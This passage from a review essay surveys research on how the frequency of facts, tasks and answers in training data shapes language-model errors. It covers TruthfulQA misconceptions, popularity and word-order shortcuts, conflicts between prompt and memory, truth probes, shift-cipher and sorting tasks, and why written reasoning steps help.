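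To check whether strange wording caused the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, which is good evidence that the false beliefs caused the errors on the original questions. The scores don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, though, because the group tried many of the questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. They also didn't count how often the false answers occur in any corpus, so the link to frequency is an inference, though a reasonable one.

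### Why larger models stopped doing worse

By January 2025 the trend had disappeared. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the test's creators, reports that scores now seem to rise as base models grow, even without later training. It also judges that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, so the test probably has little room left to distinguish between leading models. Public leaderboards don't help much with that comparison. In May 2026, the top entry on one was a model with only 8 billion weights, which scored 66.9%.

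In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared published scores for 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores first fell as model size increased, then rose. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion weights in one family to 7 billion in another. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, and its broader theory needs much more support, but the reversal agrees with what the test's creators found.

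A plausible explanation is that a small model learns the popular claim, while a larger one also learns which kinds of text repeat it and which correct it. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer training data may contain the answers.

The training objective itself seems to offer little protection against misconceptions. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then computed the correct solution's share of the probability:

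$$s = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_n}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced for the problem. A model that only matched the corpus frequencies would score exactly 0.5. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights scored 0.59, and smaller models did not favor the correct solutions. When all errors of a type followed the same false rule, the score was about 0.49, and differences in length explain most of the gap from 0.5.

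A popular misconception is more like the consistent rule, since the people who hold it all make the same mistake. The models were tiny and were doing mathematics, and in one further experiment the correct solution slightly outweighed a consistent error. Still, the result suggests that a model needs something besides consistency to reject a common falsehood, such as more frequent correct statements or signs that a source is reliable.

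### Passing the test without reading the questions

A model can also do well on TruthfulQA for reasons unrelated to truth. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so the option that differed from the others was likely to be right. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without using the questions.

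The test's creators replaced this format with a choice between one true and one false answer. Nearly all the models they tried did better on the new format than on the old format. If the models had been exploiting the paraphrases, they should have done worse without them.

The wording of the answers in each pair also partly gives away which one is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six facts about each answer's wording, such as its length, its hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier picked out the true answers 68.9% of the time. It relied mostly on negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is partly unavoidable, because the right reply to a question built on a misconception is often "no", but a model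 that habitually contradicts people would look well informed.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem, leaving 476 of 790. On the remaining pairs, the classifier did barely better than chance, while 14 open models ranked in nearly the same order as on the full test (a rank correlation of 0.92). Comparisons between models on the full test therefore seem mostly sound, even if the absolute scores are too high.

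### Which river is longer?

TruthfulQA can't show whether a model that gives a popular wrong answer had the right one available. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and also asking for the length of each river. A model that gives the right lengths but picks the wrong river had the information and didn't use it.

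The comparisons covered ten attributes: building height, mountain height, river length, city population, country population, stadium capacity, university enrolment, the atomic number of elements, the heat of peppers and people's follower counts. Most lists had about 1,000 entries, chosen for their popularity. Each entry appeared in two pairs, once with a partner from the lower half of the list and once with a partner from the upper half. Ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, answered each comparison 12 times, in six wordings and both orders.

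Every model was right much more often when the pairs were ranked by the numbers it gave than when it compared them directly. The smallest models barely beat chance on the direct comparisons. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but compared the pairs less accurately, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their errors.

Lehmann and colleagues suspected three shortcuts. A model might pick the more popular entity (measured by page views), favor whichever came first or second in the question, or rely on word association. To measure word association, they checked whether a river's name was closer to words like "longest" or words like "shortest" in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it.

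These shortcuts are hard to tell apart from knowledge. Everest is famous for being the tallest mountain, so a model that uses its height and a model that goes by fame will both choose it. Lehmann and colleagues therefore sorted the comparisons into $2^4 = 16$ groups, according to whether popularity, order, word association and the model's own numbers each pointed to the right answer. They drew the same number of comparisons from each group, so in the resulting set the more famous option is right half the time, whether or not the model's numbers point to the right answer.

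They measured each effect with a risk ratio, which is the accuracy when a cue points to the right answer divided by the accuracy when it points to the wrong one:

$$RR = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue points to the right answer})}{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue points to the wrong answer})}$$

Suppose a model is asked which of two rivers is longer. It gets 660 of 1,000 questions right when the more famous river is longer, and 550 of 1,000 right when the more famous river is shorter. The risk ratio for popularity is 0.66 / 0.55 = 1.2, where a ratio of 1 would mean that popularity made no difference. A model that chose by fame alone on 11% of questions and was right on 62% of the rest would produce the same figures.

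| Cue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order in the question | Largest of the three shortcuts in every model; almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | Higher in larger models, up to about 1.5 |

Popularity thus has a modest effect at every model size. In most of the small and medium models, the order of the two names mattered more than the model's own numbers. That order is unrelated to how often anything occurs in the corpus, so a shortcut need not be a frequency effect.

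Lehmann and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict each model's choices from the surface cues alone. For the smallest models, the classifier predicted choices better than the models' own numbers did. This comparison slightly favors the classifier, because only the classifier was trained on the model's past choices. For larger models, the numbers were the better predictor, although the classifier remained competitive.

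The larger models also relied on their own numerical estimates more selectively. They tended to follow the estimates when the two values were far apart, and to follow surface cues when the estimates were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question. The smallest models hardly made this distinction. If someone has only a vague idea of two rivers' lengths, it is sensible to go by fame. McCoy and colleagues' account also predicts this behavior, since models should favor probable answers mainly when they are uncertain.

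Written reasoning made the three Qwen3 models 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate. It also increased how often their choices agreed with their numbers by about the same amount, though agreement was still far from complete. In a sample of the reasoning, Lehmann and colleagues found that a model often seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

### Is popularity the same as frequency?

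In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Lehmann and colleagues measured popularity by page views, which had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the number of mentions in the OLMo models' corpus. When the models had to choose the more popular of two entities, their judgments correlated with those mention counts at 0.74 for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-weight model.

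Those figures somewhat overstate how closely page views track mentions in the corpus, because the sample included only the most and least mentioned entities of each type. The correlation between page views and mention counts was 0.41 among the most mentioned entities and only 0.10 among the least mentioned. Most of the rivers and stadiums in the comparison study were fairly popular. If page views are that noisy a measure of how often these rivers and stadiums appear in the corpus, the true effect of frequency could be somewhat larger than a ratio of 1.1 to 1.25.

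### Popular wrong options

Multiple-choice tests often include a wrong answer that is more famous than the right one. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied only the wrong options for each question. All three wrong options are more popular than the correct one in the version they call the popular trap, and less popular in the reverse version.

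In the trap, where every wrong option is more popular than the right one, the popularity of the chosen option correlated strongly and negatively with its being right across 22 open models. This is weak evidence, because a model that chose at random would also show a strong negative correlation. Another headline figure is that models picked popular wrong options 66% of the time. The same measure gives 50.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which got only 41.3% of the questions wrong, so the measure can't be quite what the paper describes.

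Accuracy is easier to interpret. These are the scores on one set of difficult questions:

| Model | Random wrong options | All more popular than the answer | All less popular than the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
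| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The trap didn't lower the four small models' scores. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. But the same four models lost 3 to 6 points in another version with one very popular wrong option and two moderately popular ones.

The two commercial models lost 6 to 7 points in the trap. Dividing their scores in the last column by their trap scores gives 1.15 and 1.17, within the range Lehmann and colleagues found for popularity. The studies differ too much in design for this match to be strong evidence, but both suggest that popularity changes a minority of answers.

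### Frequent associations

An answer's popularity may be too crude a predictor of a model's errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) attribute errors to particular associations that are frequent in the corpus. In their example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models say to walk, presumably because texts about short distances usually recommend it, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

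Their mathematical model has two associations competing to produce the answer, one a frequent shortcut and the other correct. With $\pi$ for the frequency of each association in the corpus, it gives roughly

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_{\text{shortcut}}}{\pi_{\text{correct}}}$$

If the shortcut is five times as frequent, the wrong answer should be at least about five times as probable. This follows only if the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two associations. Hu and colleagues present this assumption as the simplest case and accept that it fails where a model has learned from the corpus how the two associations interact.

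The experiments are more informative than the theorem. They used 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then add a fact that rules one out. The models had to choose between the two names. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had helped write the questions, to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without written reasoning. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

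Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately. On a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both of these simpler questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. In those errors, the model failed to use facts it could produce on request. More reasoning cut the error rate to 2.6%.

All the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame didn't explain the errors. For Claude on the low setting, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the rest. Perhaps models have more information about famous scientists, which makes them easier to rule out. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from associations between a person and a particular prize, field or university, but they couldn't count these associations without access to the training corpora. Their results show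 that models take shortcuts, but don't establish whether frequency is the reason.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

A prompt can also supply information that conflicts with what a model has learned. In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models gave the memorised capital more often than smaller ones. Seventeen of the 31 models gave it more often for countries with more common names. Gottesman and colleagues similarly found that frequent facts are harder to override.

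This effect of frequency disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-weight Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on 36 trillion tokens may have learned even the less common countries so well that frequency no longer matters. Alternatively, their frequency measure may have been inaccurate, since they took word frequencies from a general list and not from each model's corpus. The first explanation would fit the small gap in encoding between popular and rare facts in the largest models.

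Small changes in wording affected the answers more than frequency did. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ending the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of a question changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. It is therefore hard to generalise about whether a model relies on its memory or its prompt.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three newer commercial models with short texts about people who shared a name with a celebrity. The models had to label the person's occupation, age and country using only the text. When a text described someone with a film star's name as a 58-year-old plumber from Winnipeg, no model ever gave the star's details. This was a fairly easy test, because two people can share a name, so the text doesn't really contradict anything the models learned about the star.

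Some texts left the details out, so the right label was "cannot determine". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave that label every time, but GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes answered from memory. Given only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it labelled her an entertainer. It supplied a remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for celebrities' names than for invented ones. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 points for country.

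Of these labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity. The model was answering a question about a text with a fact from its training, not repeating a misconception. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised the difference for occupation to 29.3 points. A one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a famous name removed the difference.

Wang and Song found no clear difference in the effect between celebrities with more and fewer page views, but it was larger for people with sustained public attention (30.7 points) than for those with a single month of fame (7.3). People who stay in the news probably appear in more of the corpus, so the gap may be a frequency effect that page views don't capture.

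### Do models represent truth separately from likelihood?

All these studies use a model's answers to infer what it has learned. Another method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish true statements from false ones based on the model's internal activity. Probes can do this well on simple statements. But true statements are usually more likely as text than false ones, so a probe may only be detecting likelihood.

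Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested whether language models represent truth separately from likelihood. They trained a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that makes no factual claim. If the network represented only likelihood, the probe should also have separated true statements from false ones, but it did so poorly. This is good evidence that the models carried some information about truth beyond how likely the text was, at least for short, uncontroversial statements.

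*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) used parts of a network whose activity correlates with correct answers. On every dataset and model size in its scaling test, choosing answers by these signals was correct more often than choosing the most probable answer. So the network contained useful information that its output probabilities didn't fully reflect. However, in some of the paper's tests, such as HellaSwag, the correct answer is the most plausible ending to a passage, which is not quite the same as a true statement. Any probe trained on TruthfulQA could also be detecting the negations that Namjoo and colleagues found.

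Probes have more trouble detecting errors caused by shortcuts, which matter most here. Hu and colleagues tested three detectors, all based on internal activity, on answers about scientists from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Each score is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detectors scored 0.57 to 0.66, and 0.57 to 0.73 where the model knew both deciding facts. If the network contains a general signal for truth, these methods mostly failed to find it when a shortcut had misled the model.

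In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for evidence of beliefs in models' behavior. They asked each model 16 different questions about the same case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then tested whether a single number, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. This number ordered 80% to 95% of the cases correctly for the most capable models, and far fewer for weaker models.

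Capable models thus tend to act on one consistent estimate instead of reacting separately to each wording. That estimate may still be a popular mistake, and Smolin and Wilder didn't test misconceptions.

### What post-training does to the answer

Training after pretraining can change which answer a model gives without teaching it new facts. On TruthfulQA, base models reportedly score well below chat models of similar general ability. If both kinds of model contain about the same information, most of the difference must come from training the chat models to give accurate answers rather than likely ones. This is the best evidence that a base model often contains better information than its popular wrong answers suggest.

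Post-training can increase or reduce how often a model gives memorised answers. When Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, memorised answers fell by an average of 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and rose by 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. They fell by 5 points in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3, which were built from the same base models. Frequencies in the pretraining corpus can't explain these differences, because each post-trained model had the same pretraining as its base model.

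A model can also give the correct information and go along with the error in the same reply. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on real health questions that rest on a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the false assumption in 88% of cases but also went along with it in 73%. If both figures cover the same replies, at least 61% of them did both. A second model used as a judge gave nearly the same figures, 92% and 74%.

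## Tasks with a computable answer: does frequency still matter?

Anyone who can multiply can work out 23 × 18, even if those two numbers rarely appear together in print. Likewise, a model that follows a correct procedure should be as accurate on rare material as on common material. If a model's accuracy rises with how often the material appears in its training data, the model either lacks the procedure or doesn't follow it reliably.

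### Frequent numbers

The best-known early test, now mostly of historical interest, comes from Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They showed GPT-J a few solved examples and asked it to multiply a number below 100 by a number from 1 to 50. They also counted how often each first number occurs in the Pile, GPT-J's corpus. Their measure is the performance gap:

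$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\Omega_{>90\%}) - \text{Acc}(\Omega_{<10\%})$$

The first term is the average accuracy on questions that use the most frequent tenth of the numbers, and the second is the same average for the least frequent tenth.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and the gap in accuracy between the most and least frequent numbers was 77.6 percentage points. Accuracy can't exceed 100% or fall below zero, so GPT-J must have been right at least 77.6% of the time on the most frequent numbers and at most 22.4% of the time on the least frequent. On addition problems, it scored 88.2% overall and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so the model had plenty of text to learn them from.

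Frequent numbers are often small or round, like 2 or 10, which makes them easier to multiply. A schoolchild who had never seen the Pile would also do better on them. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that confounders may remain. One of their comparisons partly avoids this problem. GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between questions with 23 and questions with 24, which are almost the same size. But 24 is also the product of several small numbers, which might make it easier to work with.

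Another of their tasks was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With two solved examples, GPT-J got 76.5% of these conversions right, with a gap of 38.8 points. With eight examples, it got 99.6% right and the gap was zero. Converting years to months requires multiplying by 12, and GPT-J got only 56.7% of those conversions right with sixteen examples, with a gap of 58.7 points. A model that makes almost no mistakes has no room for a gap, so the decades result shows only that frequency stops mattering once a task is easy enough.

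Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the arithmetic test on models of eight sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order. They saved copies of each model throughout training to see when the frequency effect appeared. It emerged about 45% of the way through, in models with at least 2.8 billion weights, and the gap in multiplication accuracy between common and rare numbers then widened. The smaller models got nearly everything wrong, which left no room for a gap. We might expect the gap to narrow in a model that was gradually working out how to multiply, but it would widen in one that learned the easy numbers first. The experiment rules out differences in architecture and corpus as explanations, but not the easiness of round numbers.

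Counting is a better test, because a list of 30 words is no easier to count than a list of 29. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 count lists of up to 100 items, and compared accuracy with both the size of the correct number and its frequency in the web corpus C4. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size when counting words, and 0.88 and 0.76 when counting letters. Frequency was also the better predictor for GPT-3.5. Some correct answers may be lucky, since a model that tends to guess round numbers will be right when the answer is round, but that tendency is itself a frequency effect.

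### Common and rare versions of the same task

In their main experiments, McCoy and colleagues compare pairs of tasks that need the same kind of work but differ in how often they appear on the web. One task is decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter is replaced by the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the cipher. Other shifts are rare. The researchers told the models which shift to undo and gave them one worked example.

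GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences in a shift cipher when the shift was 1 and 76% when it was 3, but only 2% when it was 2. Its score was below 3% for every shift other than 1, 3 and 13. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because a shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
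| Translating into Pig Latin | Ending "-ay" | 39% | Invented ending "-uv" | 13% |
| Forming a word from a list of words | From their first letters | 76% | From their second letters | 3% |
| Applying a linear function | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

Pig Latin is a children's game in which the speaker moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "-ay", turning "frogs" into "ogsfray". Players use different endings for words that start with a vowel, and McCoy and colleagues found four on the web. GPT-4 was more accurate at translating into the more common versions, from 23% for the rarest to 42% for the most common. Its accuracy in translating back into English did not differ significantly between versions, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than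 producing one.

Some pairs are more convincing than others. Finding a word's second letter may take slightly more work than finding its first, even though GPT-4 could spell nearly every word in a separate test. The sorting result has the best control. In web text, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order for numbers come up about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so reverse order isn't much harder in itself.

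GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the type of document matters. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, while a shift of 13 appears mostly in forum posts. If they're right, the number of explanations a model trains on may affect its performance more than the number of enciphered messages.

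### Probable and improbable answers

A second set of experiments kept the task the same and varied how probable the correct answer was as text. The probable answers were sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For a middle group, the researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of these altered sentences to make the improbable group.

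| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Putting a reversed list of words in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Moving each "a", "an" or "the" back one place | 83% | 2% |

These are GPT-4's scores. In the last task, the question is as improbable as the answer, so it is harder to tell which one causes the errors. In other tasks, improbable questions lowered accuracy less than improbable answers did, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted from Bayes' rule. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher, it was right 21% of the time for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones.

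McCoy and colleagues changed one word in an ordinary sentence to make it odd, enciphered the result and asked GPT-4 and a second model to decode it. Both models restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the correct one, for example by changing "their owl" to "their own". When the cipher shifted each letter by 10 places, which GPT-4 could barely decode, it sometimes produced famous lines unrelated to the message, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. GPT-4's output depended more on what people commonly write when it was worse at the task. People also correct oddities without noticing when they copy text, so such slips don't prove that a model has no decoding procedure, but this comparison doesn't explain the lines from Hamlet.

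### What reasoning models changed

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tests to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better than GPT-4, especially on rare versions of the tasks. On the original test sets, it scored about the same on common and rare versions. It correctly formed a word from the second letters of a list of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

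The group made two of the tasks harder, because a model that gets nearly everything right can't show much of a difference. For sorting, every word began with "i", so the model had to compare at least the second letters. Alphabetical order then became easier for o1 than reverse order. For ciphers, o1 did equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answers were probable sentences, but better with 13 when the answers were less probable.

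Output probability still affected o1's accuracy. In decoding ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, a gap of 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. Training on reasoning had raised accuracy across the range but hadn't narrowed the gap.

OpenAI hid o1's written reasoning but disclosed its length, which gives another measure of difficulty. In all four tasks where the researchers varied output probability, o1 tended to write more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also wrote far more when forming words from second letters than from first letters, even though it got almost all of both right. For the other rare tasks, apart from ciphers, the length hardly differed from that for the common versions. Frequency can therefore affect how much reasoning a model does even when its accuracy is nearly perfect.

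McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations. The model generates its reasoning one token at a time and, as usual, is biased towards probable text. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and select the one whose answer looks most plausible.

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole design on a reasoning model released since. The original tasks may well be too easy for the leading models of late 2026, and it is unclear how much output probability still affects those models on harder tasks. A few later studies cover parts of the design. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), the closest of these to a test of newer models, reports shift-cipher results for several reasoning models, including o3-mini on a low setting. Its method generates better instructions for a task, and these helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the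 alphabet. This suggests that rare shifts were difficult partly because models did not set out a procedure they could follow.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string contains no evidence for any of the 26 possible shifts, so an unbiased model would give each a probability of about 4%. All three models clearly preferred some shifts to others, each in its own pattern. This shows a bias but not how much it harms accuracy. The answers were also numbers, so a model might have favoured a number because it is common in other kinds of text.

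Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, at the end of 2024. They used 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words:

| GPT-4o's accuracy | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding, nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding, English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
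| Encoding, nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

The familiar shift's advantage in decoding disappears with nonsense words. (The difference between 28% and 40% is only three texts.) Musawi and Lu think GPT-4o had memorised the enciphered forms of common English words at a shift of 3. This is plausible, because a general pull towards real words would help at every shift and so doesn't explain why a shift of 3 did best.

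They also asked GPT-4o to write out a table showing what each letter becomes, and then use it. Every valid table it wrote was correct, but it usually failed to apply the table to a whole text. With this prompt, it got only 10% of the English texts right at a shift of 6, and 2% at a shift of 9.

### Why written steps help

GPT-4o was far better at decoding English than at encoding it. It wrote out the letter substitutions before answering when it decoded, but gave only the answer when it encoded. It isn't obvious why writing more text would help, since it supplies no new information about the world.

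Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that reasoning in steps helps because each training document covers only a few closely related things. An encyclopedia article on France names its capital, and the article on Paris describes the city's climate, but few texts discuss the climate of "France's capital". A model asked about that climate can first write "the capital of France is Paris" and then answer a more common question, about the climate of Paris.

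Write $A$ for what the question gives, $C$ for what it asks about and $B$ for something that connects them. If $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

As an invented example, suppose $B$ is 90% likely given $A$, and $C$ is 90% likely with $B$ and 10% likely without it, regardless of $A$. The probability of $C$ given $A$ is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Suppose also that $C$ is true 30% of the time overall. A model whose training data never paired $A$ and $C$ might answer 0.30, the overall frequency of $C$, even though it has learned both links accurately.

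Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than answering directly in a simple case. In this case, the variables form a chain and only neighbours ever appear together in training. They also trained small transformers on artificial worlds with 100 on-off variables. Each training text gave the values of a small group of variables. The researchers kept certain pairs from ever appearing in the same text, then asked the models about those pairs.

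Models that could write down other variables before answering did much better than models that had to answer at once, but only if the training texts grouped variables that influenced each other. If the texts contained nearly all the variables, writing out steps made little difference. If the groups were unrelated to the true influences, the models had no reliable links to chain together, and their answers stayed close to the overall frequencies. Writing down irrelevant variables didn't help either. A model trained on texts containing all the variables, including the tested pairs, needed over three times as much training to answer directly as well as models trained on grouped variables did with steps.

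The experiment used small models in very simple worlds, so it shows one possible reason written steps help, but not that this is the whole reason in commercial models. It does suggest that frequency could help explain correct answers even to rare questions, since every step towards the answer may be common.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, develop this into a theory of how models generalise. If each step depends only on the last few tokens, a model can solve an enormous number of problems with a small set of steps. In addition on paper, for example, each column involves two digits and possibly a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, while there are nearly $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers. A corpus can easily contain all 200 cases but only a tiny fraction of the sums.

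One paper proves that the number of training examples a model needs grows with the number of distinct steps, and that the number of possible solutions can be vastly larger. In its experiments, small transformers trained on as few as one in $10^{11}$ of the possible solutions gave over 95% of the possible solutions at least a tenth of their ideal probability. The transformers also gave a non-trivial probability to solutions longer than any in the training data.

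One experiment showed a limit to this. The researchers relabelled the tokens differently in each block of a solution, so that one step looked like several although the underlying structure stayed the same. The transformers needed about as many examples as if these were separate steps. They had learned the steps as written and missed the simpler structure beneath. This resembles what happened when Kambhampati's group disguised the names in Blocks World.

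Real reasoning seems to consist partly of such local steps. Nadgir and colleagues let two Qwen3 models use only the question and the most recent part of their own reasoning, which was less than a tenth of the reasoning's average length. Both models kept at least 90% of their usual accuracy on school mathematics and at least 65% of it on graduate-level science questions. The drop on the harder questions suggests that solving them depends more on what the model wrote much earlier.

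### Altered problems and random languages

If a model has learned steps that work only on the usual form of a problem, it should do worse when the problem is changed. McCoy and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues that tested this. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from 0. Wu and colleagues asked models what a program would do if Python counted from 1 instead, and made similar changes to other tasks. The models reliably did worse on the altered versions.

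This design has a weakness that McCoy and colleagues' pairs mostly avoid. In an altered task, the model must suppress a habit as well as follow a rule, so its mistakes don't necessarily show that it lacks the underlying skill. Someone who knows how to drive also makes mistakes after moving to a country where people drive on the other side. Reasoning models also cope better with altered tasks, as they did on the disguised Blocks World problems.

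Another approach is to avoid familiar problems. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, generated random rules for strings of the letters a, b and c. Each rule is a machine with three states, each marked "accept" or "reject", and each letter in the string moves the machine to one of these states. For example, such a machine can check whether a string contains an even number of a's. There are 78,786 of these machines, and choosing among them at random avoids favouring the rules that people write about.

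In one task, the models received 30 letters and the machine's output after each of the first 29, and had to predict the last output. In the other, they received 30 accepted strings and had to complete a new one. Gupta and colleagues compared the models with n-gram counters, which find an earlier occurrence of the last few symbols in the prompt and copy what followed.

| Method | Predicting the verdict | Completing a string |
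|---|---|---|
| 4-gram counter | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5, not told what kind of rule to expect | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5, told how the machines work | 96.7% | 66.0% or 87.5%, depending on the wording |
| Trying every possible machine | 96.4% | 100.0% |

Every language model did worse than the 4-gram counter when the model had to infer the kind of rule. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language. They tested GPT-5 on only 30 machines, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

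This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model is a much more powerful n-gram model, because a plain n-gram model would have done better here. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models have a general ability to find rules. With information about how the machines worked, GPT-5 predicted verdicts as well as an exhaustive search did, so it could do the computation. It didn't do it when nothing in the prompt identified the problem as a familiar type. On the second task, it scored slightly below the counter even with the most helpful wording.

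A model may have a procedure that works on any input, yet use it only when the prompt resembles texts in which people use that procedure. Frequency could then affect when the model uses the procedure, an effect that accuracy tests easily miss. This would be similar to a model failing to recall a fact it has stored.

### Do people match patterns too?

In all these arguments, sensitivity to wording and content counts as a sign that a model isn't really reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, object that people are sensitive to the same things. In an earlier study by Lupyan, people who could state the rule for even numbers sometimes misclassified 798 as odd. Many who classified it correctly still said it was "less even" than 400.

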